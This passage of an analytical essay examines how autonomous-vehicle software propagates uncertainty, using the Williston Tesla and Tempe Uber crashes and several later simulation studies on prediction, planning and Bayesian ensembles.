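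Two of the measures proposed in the paper evaluate the software's probabilities. Calibration plots compare these probabilities with how often the events happen. If one oncoming car in ten turns, software that gives every car a 10% chance of turning is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless to a planner. The other measure is the logarithm of the probability that the software gave to the actual outcome. If an oncoming car turns, software that gave the turn 35% scores ln 0.35 ≈ −1.05, and software that gave it 2% scores −3.9. A hard prediction of "no turn" gives the turn a probability of zero, so it scores minus infinity. McAllister and colleagues prefer log probabilities for the prediction layer, tested on scenes that were not in the training data.

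"Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety" is less definite about how to grade decisions. It suggests minimising either the probability of a collision or the expected number of road users hit, while also counting comfort and the distance left to the destination. The two safety measures can rank the same options differently. A 1% chance of hitting five people at a bus stop is a lower probability of a collision than a 2% chance of hitting one cyclist, but a higher expected number of people hit (0.05 versus 0.02). Neither measure reflects how badly anyone is hurt. A planner could also cap the probability of a collision and optimise comfort and progress under the cap, so that a smoother ride could never justify exceeding it.

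The authors ultimately want to judge each component by what it does for the whole car, which makes credit hard to assign. They suggest the *Shapley value* from game theory, which averages a component's contribution over every order in which engineers might add the components. Suppose better perception alone prevents one crash, better prediction alone prevents one, and both together prevent ten. Each then gets credit for five. The authors admit that this method is difficult to scale to a large system.

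### Williston, 2016

A Tesla driver died near Williston, Florida, in the crash that McAllister and colleagues blame on a trailer mistaken for sky. His car was on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, when it drove under a trailer crossing the highway. McAllister and colleagues cite a report by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for their account.

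Tesla had offered much the same explanation in 2016. FOX 13 Seattle's *Tesla confirms first 'Autopilot' death after Model S slams into tractor trailer* quotes the company's statement that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the white trailer against a "brightly lit sky". DW's *Tesla admits first self-driving auto fatality* (2016) describes this as the camera failing to distinguish the trailer from the sky.

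Investigators explained the crash differently. NHTSA reported that the emergency braking gave no warning and never activated, and it closed its inquiry in January 2017 without identifying a defect. Braking systems of that generation were meant to prevent rear-end collisions, and NHTSA said they were not designed to work reliably when a vehicle crossed the car's path. When NHTSA tested a Tesla and a Mercedes on a track, neither responded effectively to crossing vehicles. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency that investigates accidents, agreed. According to its report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Tesla's system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck". A witness to the crash said that sun glare was not a problem. Investigators recovered images from the car's camera, but none related to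 the crash, so nobody can check what the camera captured.

Both explanations could be partly right. When the camera saw an object in the car's path but could not classify it as a vehicle, the car would brake only if the radar detected the object too. The camera might have failed on a pale trailer against a pale sky, and the car might therefore not have braked. Combining the two sensors' outputs according to their probabilities, as "Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety" recommends, might then have helped, but only if Tesla had also built software that expected crossing traffic and braked for it. The Williston crash is therefore weak evidence for passing uncertainty from one component to the next.

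The crash also doesn't quite fit the idea of an accident as an unexpected result, because the manufacturer knew about the limitation. Tesla's manual told drivers to use Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let them use it on this road, which had side turnings and crossing traffic. This was a simple kind of distributional shift that a digital map alone could have detected. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

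The board named the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The board listed the Autopilot design that permitted this as a contributing factor.

### Tempe, 2018

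The next crash is much better evidence that losing information between components can kill. On a March night in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test vehicle struck a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk, and she died. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out what the software made of her:

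| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
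| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its *tracking history*, meaning its earlier positions, and from a goal that depended on its label. It normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would continue along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's history. This happened several times as a woman walked steadily across the road, and each time the software treated her as a new object that had never moved.

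Her positions alone would have been enough for a good forecast. From the distances in the NTSB's account, she was about 3 metres from the central kerb 5.6 seconds before impact and about 6 metres from it 3.9 seconds before, so she was moving at roughly 1.8 metres per second. If she continued in a straight line for another 3.9 seconds, she would be about 13 metres from the kerb, inside the car's lane, which ran from about 10 to 14 metres. With 3.9 seconds left, the car was 74 metres away, and it could have stopped in about 42 metres even within Uber's limits on automatic braking.

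The pipeline here discarded a record of movement, which is simpler information than a probability. Passing on a spread of labels might have helped, because a system that holds "60% vehicle, 40% bicycle" has less reason to start again when the most likely label changes. After the crash, Uber fixed the problem more directly by keeping the movement history regardless of the label. It also let the software assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, which it previously could not do. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software braked more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the pedestrian. This result is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself, on a crash whose details it already knew.

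The missing goal is an example of misspecification. A Bayesian version of the old software that had the same goals and also dropped the history would have averaged "stationary" with "along the lane", and no mixture of those represents a person crossing the road. A novelty alarm might not have gone off either, because the situation was familiar. Uber's vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers.

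The decision stage had a further problem. The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for a full second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and it relied on the human operator to step in. However, the system did not sound an alert until 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid radar interference.

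### Were these technical failures?

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) use both crashes to argue that the 2016 framework is too narrow. They classify the crashes under safe exploration, because companies were collecting data and testing unfinished products among people who had not agreed to take part. In their view, everyone should have expected the software to fail, so the important question is why the safeguards failed too. The Tesla driver could have overridden Autopilot at any time, and Uber's managers could have watched video of their operators. They conclude that researchers should study engineering practice, real cases and the people affected, as well as the designer's intentions.

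The Tempe investigation gives them plenty of support. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. Earlier in the trip, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. Supervisors rarely reviewed the videos that would have shown such behaviour. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

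But Raji and Dobbe overstate what the investigators found. They call Uber's "inadequate safety culture" the official cause, whereas the NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and traced contributing factors to the company's safety culture. They also describe the Tesla driver as "bewildered and terrified", but the NTSB found no sign that he was aware of the truck.

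"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" doesn't adequately explain either death, since an attentive person could probably have prevented both. Its framework still seems defensible, because the paper set out to list technical problems for machine-learning researchers and never offered a complete theory of why crashes happen. It names policy and misuse as separate subjects, and its definition of an accident leaves room for implementation errors. The technical faults at Tempe were real, and Uber could fix them. Better software would have mattered even with the same careless supervision, because a car that braked in time would not have needed the operator.

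Better software also makes it harder for drivers to stay attentive. The NTSB cites research showing that people monitor a system less well when it rarely fails, so until the system no longer needs a human backup, each improvement can make that backup less reliable. The board's March 2026 findings on Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, give a recent example of overreliance.

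The Cambridge proposal could connect the two sides of the dispute here. McAllister and colleagues imagined an alarm that would sound when the car does not know what to do. At Tempe, the label began switching back and forth 3.8 seconds before impact. The NTSB estimated that a driver who braked fully by about 2 seconds before impact could have stopped in time, so an alarm at the first switch would have left the operator 1.8 seconds to look up and brake. She turned the wheel about one second after looking up. But an alarm that sounded at every change of label might go off so often that operators would learn to ignore it.

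## Has evidence since 2017 supported the argument?

Two prediction models from 2022 partly filled the gap that McAllister and colleagues had identified between perception and prediction. PSU-TF takes uncertainty about an object's position and movement as input, while HAICU, whose paper McAllister co-wrote, uses the perception system's probabilities for what the object is. Researchers have since tested, mostly in simulators, whether cars drive better when their software receives such information.

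### Does passing on uncertainty improve driving?

In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026), Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, including McAllister, compared HAICU with an older predictor, Trajectron++. Both use the same underlying network, but only HAICU receives label probabilities. The researchers trained both on the same recordings of real traffic, then connected each to the same planner. Each predictor outputs several possible paths for every nearby road user, with a region of uncertainty around each future position. The planner keeps the car out of those regions.

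The tests used scenarios from nuPlan, a planning benchmark, and were closed-loop, meaning that the car's actions changed what happened next. The simulated traffic also reacted to the car. A third predictor assumed that everyone would keep moving at their current velocity and put a small region of fixed size around each predicted position. The table gives nuPlan's overall score for planning 3 and 8 seconds ahead. Progress is the distance covered relative to an expert driver.

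| Predictor | Score, 3 s | Score, 8 s | Progress, 8 s | Time to collision, 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAICU | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 2.52 s |
| Trajectron++ | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 1.19 s |
| Constant velocity | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 1.69 s |

The scores have standard errors of 0.04 to 0.06, so HAICU's lead of 0.24 over Trajectron++ at 8 seconds is unlikely to be due to chance. Its lead over the constant-velocity predictor at that horizon could be due to chance, as could both of its leads at 3 seconds.

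A bigger problem is that this experiment did not test the 2017 paper's claim that a car drives better when its planner accounts for perception's uncertainty at that moment. nuPlan supplies no label probabilities, so HAICU had none to pass on during the driving tests. Training with label probabilities may have improved HAICU's forecasts, which would be useful in itself.

Shah and colleagues attribute HAICU's success to better calibration, but its calibration error on nuPlan was the same as Trajectron++'s at 8 seconds (0.13) and slightly worse at 3 seconds (0.19 against 0.17). However, HAICU gave higher probability to the paths that road users took, and the regions it predicted were much smaller. At 8 seconds, its entropy was 2.74 against 4.61 for Trajectron++, which means that Trajectron++ spread each forecast over roughly 6.5 times as much ground. A planner that has to avoid so much of the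 road will struggle to make progress.

The size of the regions can't be the whole explanation, because Trajectron++ still scored below HAICU when Shah and colleagues rescaled them. Shrinking HAICU's variances to a third raised its score from 0.73 to 0.77, and multiplying them by five lowered it to 0.64, which suggests that its regions were too large. Cutting the variances of Trajectron++ to a quarter only raised its score from 0.56 to 0.58. Shah and colleagues think its regions were often in the wrong place, and show an example where it failed to predict that a car behind would turn right.

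They conclude that a planner like theirs benefits more from good probability distributions than from accurate point forecasts. The constant-velocity predictor's results don't fit this conclusion well. Its distributions were by far the worst of the three, because it assigned almost no probability to many of the paths that road users took, but it beat Trajectron++ at both horizons. At 8 seconds it also had the most accurate point forecasts.

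Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, come closer to testing the original proposal because they use uncertainty from a Bayesian neural network to control the car. Their simulated car follows another car and keeps to its lane. Ordinary vision software estimates the car's heading, its offset from the lane centre and the distance to the car in front. A small Bayesian network, trained on 5,000 pairs of estimated and true values, then produces a set of states the car might be in, and the controller acts on the riskiest. For example, if the vision software estimates a gap of 20 metres but the set includes gaps as short as 14, the car behaves as though the gap were 14.

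Miao and colleagues tested all 54 combinations of three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in every run. With the vision software, it was safe in the nine clear-weather runs but crashed or left its lane in the other 45. The correction made 33 of those 45 runs safe and kept the other nine safe. Corrected runs took only 2.8% longer on average than runs with perfect perception, so the car did not avoid failures by driving very slowly.

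In the 12 remaining failures, the true state sometimes fell outside the set that the Bayesian network had produced, as it did in 8.8% of the test data. The choice of controller also seems to have mattered, since nine of the 12 failures involved the same controller and another controller had none.

This is good evidence that a controller can use uncertainty to prevent crashes. It is weaker evidence that the network needs to be Bayesian, because Miao and colleagues did not compare their Bayesian network with an ordinary network that predicts a range, or with a fixed safety margin. Their network also receives only the vision software's three estimates, not the image, so it could not detect that a scene looks unfamiliar.

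### An intersection without neural networks

*Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (Xu, Park and colleagues, 2026) simulates a situation much like the 2017 example. A car crosses an intersection with no traffic lights while another car goes straight, turns left or turns right. The tracking software runs one filter for each manoeuvre and uses Bayes' rule to update each manoeuvre's probability as new position measurements arrive. It then forecasts a path for each manoeuvre, with uncertainty that grows along the path.

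From a forecast, the pipeline calculates the probability of a collision as

P = 1 − Φ(d/σ)

where d is the predicted gap between the cars at their closest, σ is the combined uncertainty about that gap, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the gap is 2 metres and σ is 1 metre, P is about 2.3%. If σ is half a metre, P is about 0.003%. The car gives way when P exceeds 1%, so the same predicted gap can lead to either decision. The planner never handles these probabilities itself. It receives a rectangle of lane that it may use, which makes its own calculation simple.

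| Planner | Collisions | Reached the exit | Time per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues' pipeline | 0% | 100% | 12.7 ms |
| Deterministic | 36% | 64% | 18.0 ms |
| Chance-constrained | 10% | 58% | 22.6 ms |

Each planner had 100 trials. No collisions in 100 trials is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

The comparison with the deterministic planner exaggerates the benefit of propagating uncertainty. That planner assumed the other car would continue straight, and 35 of its 36 collisions happened when the other car turned left. The result therefore mainly shows that a self-driving car should allow for the possibility that another car will turn.

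The chance-constrained planner is more informative, because it received the same manoeuvre probabilities and forecasts as the successful pipeline. It had to find a path that kept the risk below a limit at every step. As the forecasts became less certain, the required clearance grew wider than the lane, and in 14.2% of planning cycles no acceptable path existed. In those cycles the planner repeated its last workable command, which sometimes caused a crash. In 32 trials the car neither crashed nor reached the exit. A planner therefore needs a way to act when uncertainty is high, in addition to the uncertainty estimates themselves.

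Xu and colleagues also removed parts of their pipeline. Replacing the manoeuvre probabilities with certainty about a randomly chosen manoeuvre, which was wrong two-thirds of the time, led to collisions in 29% of trials. Assuming straight-line motion led to collisions in 9%. Even near-perfect position measurements led to collisions in 5%, because the car became more confident and left too little room to brake. The uncertainty had been serving as a safety margin, though a fixed margin might have provided some of the same protection. Caution also made the car slower. When the other car went straight, crossing took 13.1 seconds on average, compared with 7.7 with the deterministic planner.

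The pipeline also commits to one manoeuvre earlier than the 2017 paper recommends, because it bases its decision on only the most likely one. Suppose the other car has a 67.2% chance of going straight, which is harmless, and a 32.8% chance of turning, which would cause a crash half the time. The overall risk is 16.4%, far above the 1% limit, but the pipeline would assess only the harmless manoeuvre. Xu and colleagues defend their choice on the grounds that a weighted average can understate the danger of an unlikely manoeuvre, but ignoring that manoeuvre understates the danger even more. The pipeline partly compensates for this by increasing the uncertainty about the other car's position when the manoeuvre probabilities are close together.

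In tests with small wheeled robots, the pipeline avoided a collision in all four scenarios. In one, the other robot zigzagged, which was not among the programmed manoeuvres. The probabilities assigned to those manoeuvres swung back and forth, and the estimated risk stayed high enough for the first robot to wait. At Tempe, by contrast, Uber's software discarded an object's tracking history whenever it reclassified the object. The zigzag test is only one case, but it shows that a system with an incomplete list of possibilities can still respond cautiously to something not on the list.

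Xu and colleagues used classical filters throughout, with position measurements instead of camera images. Their results therefore support passing uncertainty down the pipeline, but not Bayesian deep learning in particular.

### Which uncertainty is worth resolving?

In *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, the car can ask a large vision-language model in the cloud for help, but does so only if the answer is likely to improve its plan. If J(base) is the cost of the present plan and J(ξ) is the cost of the best plan in a sampled version of the scene, the expected planning gain is the average of

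[J(base) − J(ξ)] / J(base)

Suppose driving around a possible obstacle carries a penalty of 100, and in half of the sampled scenes the car could go straight with a penalty of 70. Asking for help would reduce the expected penalty by 15%, and the car asks if this reduction outweighs the expense and delay.

On a simulated route of about 110 metres with two clusters of unfamiliar objects, this system requested help twice and took 22.4 seconds on average. A system that requested help every five seconds did so four times and averaged 24.1 seconds. In a scene with an unfamiliar moving vehicle, the selective system detected that overtaking might be possible and finished in 17.3 seconds instead of 23.4. With one unfamiliar object or none, requesting help on a fixed schedule was slightly faster.

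The principle is sound, but this formula suits efficiency better than safety. It compares the present plan with what the car could do if the scene turned out to be easier. If a sampled scene contains a hidden danger, the best plan for that scene scores worse than the present one, so the "gain" is negative, even though the information would be most valuable then. The system reduces this problem by starting from a cautious view of the scene, with enlarged obstacles, but it can still miss objects. In the final test, its onboard detector flagged only 61% of objects of unfamiliar types.

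### Is Bayesian deep learning the best source of uncertainty?

McAllister and colleagues preferred Bayesian deep learning and had doubts about ensembles, which *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) had proposed as an alternative to Monte Carlo dropout. To make an ensemble, engineers train several copies of a network on the same data, each from different random starting weights. They average the networks' predictions and treat disagreement between them as uncertainty.

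One argument for ensembles is that they may do better when none of the models under consideration is right. Suppose 20% of oncoming cars turn, and the software considers only two hypotheses, 1% and 39%. With enough data, Bayes' rule will put almost all the probability on 39%. An even mixture of the two gives the correct 20%. Errors usually won't cancel exactly, as they do here, but the example shows how combining wrong models can work better than choosing the best of them.

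Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2019), in *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*, tested ensembles against dropout on two driving tasks, estimating distances and labelling street scenes. They trained the networks only on computer-generated images and tested them on real ones, to imitate a change of conditions. Ensembles were consistently better at assigning high uncertainty to the predictions with the largest errors. For distances, calibration improved as networks were added to the ensemble but worsened as dropout passes were added. For street scenes, more passes helped dropout somewhat, but it remained overconfident.

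Gustafsson and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the posterior, which has many separate peaks, each a different way to fit the training data. Networks trained from different starting points are likely to reach different peaks, so even a few can capture much of the variety. The researchers acknowledge that careful tuning might let dropout close the gap on individual tasks.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran a broader test on images, text and advertising data. They distorted two standard photograph collections in 16 ways, each at five strengths. Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the distortion increased. Ensembles performed best under strong distortion, and five networks were enough for most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help, so an ensemble's advantage does not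 come from size alone. Adjusting an ordinary network's confidence on familiar images calibrated it well for similar images, but much less well for distorted ones.

One exception was a Bayesian method called stochastic variational inference, tested on small images of handwritten digits. It was the least accurate method on normal images but gave the best probabilities when the digits were heavily rotated or shifted. It was also less often confidently wrong.

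These experiments are evidence against dropout more than against the Bayesian idea. Gustafsson and colleagues point out that an ensemble can itself be seen as approximate Bayesian inference, with each network treated as a sample from the posterior. On small problems, ensembles came closer than dropout to the results of a slow but highly accurate Bayesian method. The experiments also support one of the 2017 paper's premises, that averaging over several plausible networks gives better probabilities in unfamiliar conditions than relying on one. McAllister himself worked with ensembles in a 2018 paper on reinforcement learning, written with Chua, Calandra and Levine, which Gustafsson and colleagues cite.

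Ensembles don't solve the problem of speed, since five networks take about five times as much computing as one. The 2019 evidence also doesn't settle what engineers should use now. More recent work on driving has mostly added to the doubts about dropout. In Beemelmanns and colleagues' 2026 tests, dropout made an object detector's calibration worse even in normal conditions.

Bickford Smith and colleagues' criticism of dividing uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic does not weaken the case for ensembles, because Gustafsson's and Ovadia's teams largely judged uncertainty by comparing predictions with outcomes. Recent driving systems often work without a separate epistemic estimate. *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, for example, uses a confidence threshold to flag unfamiliar objects and a learned variance for their positions, both of which a single network can produce in one pass.

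### What did builders adopt?

Alex Kendall and Amar Shah, who co-wrote the paper, founded the British self-driving company Wayve in 2017 and built it around end-to-end learning. This is consistent with McAllister and colleagues' conference slides, in which Kendall moved from separate modules to work by Bojarski and colleagues on learning to steer directly from images. The choice shows confidence in joint training, which is only one part of the 2017 proposal, and is not evidence for or against Bayesian deep learning.

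In an end-to-end system, perception does not have to make a hard prediction, such as the label "bin", before planning begins, because the parts of the system can exchange internal features, which are long lists of numbers. In principle, training could teach the network to preserve any uncertainty that matters for driving. Xu and colleagues object that engineers then have no explicit safety margin to inspect. *SUPER-AD* argues that current end-to-end planners treat what they perceive as fully reliable and can be confidently wrong about where the road is.

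SUPER-AD is a camera-only end-to-end system that uses Kendall and Gal's method to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. For each point on an overhead map, its network predicts a score for every label and a spread around that score. It draws samples from this distribution and averages them to get p, the probability that the car can drive there. It then calculates

S = p(1 − H) + 0.5H

where H is the entropy of p, which is 0 when the system is certain and 1 when p is 0.5. A point that is 90% likely to be drivable gets an S of about 0.71. Each possible path receives the lowest S along its route, and the planner favours paths with higher values.

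H depends only on p, so the formula does not add a separate penalty for uncertainty. S always rises with p, so ranking paths by their lowest S gives the same order as ranking them by their lowest p. The averaged probability already contains the information about uncertainty, and the formula changes how strongly the map influences the planner. This again suggests that good ordinary probabilities may provide much of the benefit.

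That benefit was modest but useful in tests on difficult and safety-critical scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark, which scores driving out of 100:

| Version of SUPER-AD | Score |
|---|---|
| Map without uncertainty | 66.55 |
| Map with uncertainty | 69.19 |
| Map without uncertainty, plus training to follow lanes | 67.78 |
| Map with uncertainty, plus training to follow lanes | 69.74 |

Adding uncertainty raised the score by 2.6 points without the lane training and by 2.0 points with it. The full system beat DiffusionDrive, which scored 66.24 despite also using lidar, but remained far below the human drivers' 89.74. On the complete test set, which includes easier scenes, its lead over DiffusionDrive shrank to 0.3 points. Uncertainty is more useful in hard scenes, as we would expect from the 2017 argument.

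The form of the uncertainty also mattered. Attaching it to a map made of boundary lines gave a score of 59.02, slightly below the 59.70 of a version with no such map. In NAVSIM, other road users do not react to the car, so the test cannot show whether a cautious path would cause trouble a few seconds later. *SUPER-AD* leaves uncertainty about the model itself to future work, so the system has no separate warning for a scene unlike anything in its training.
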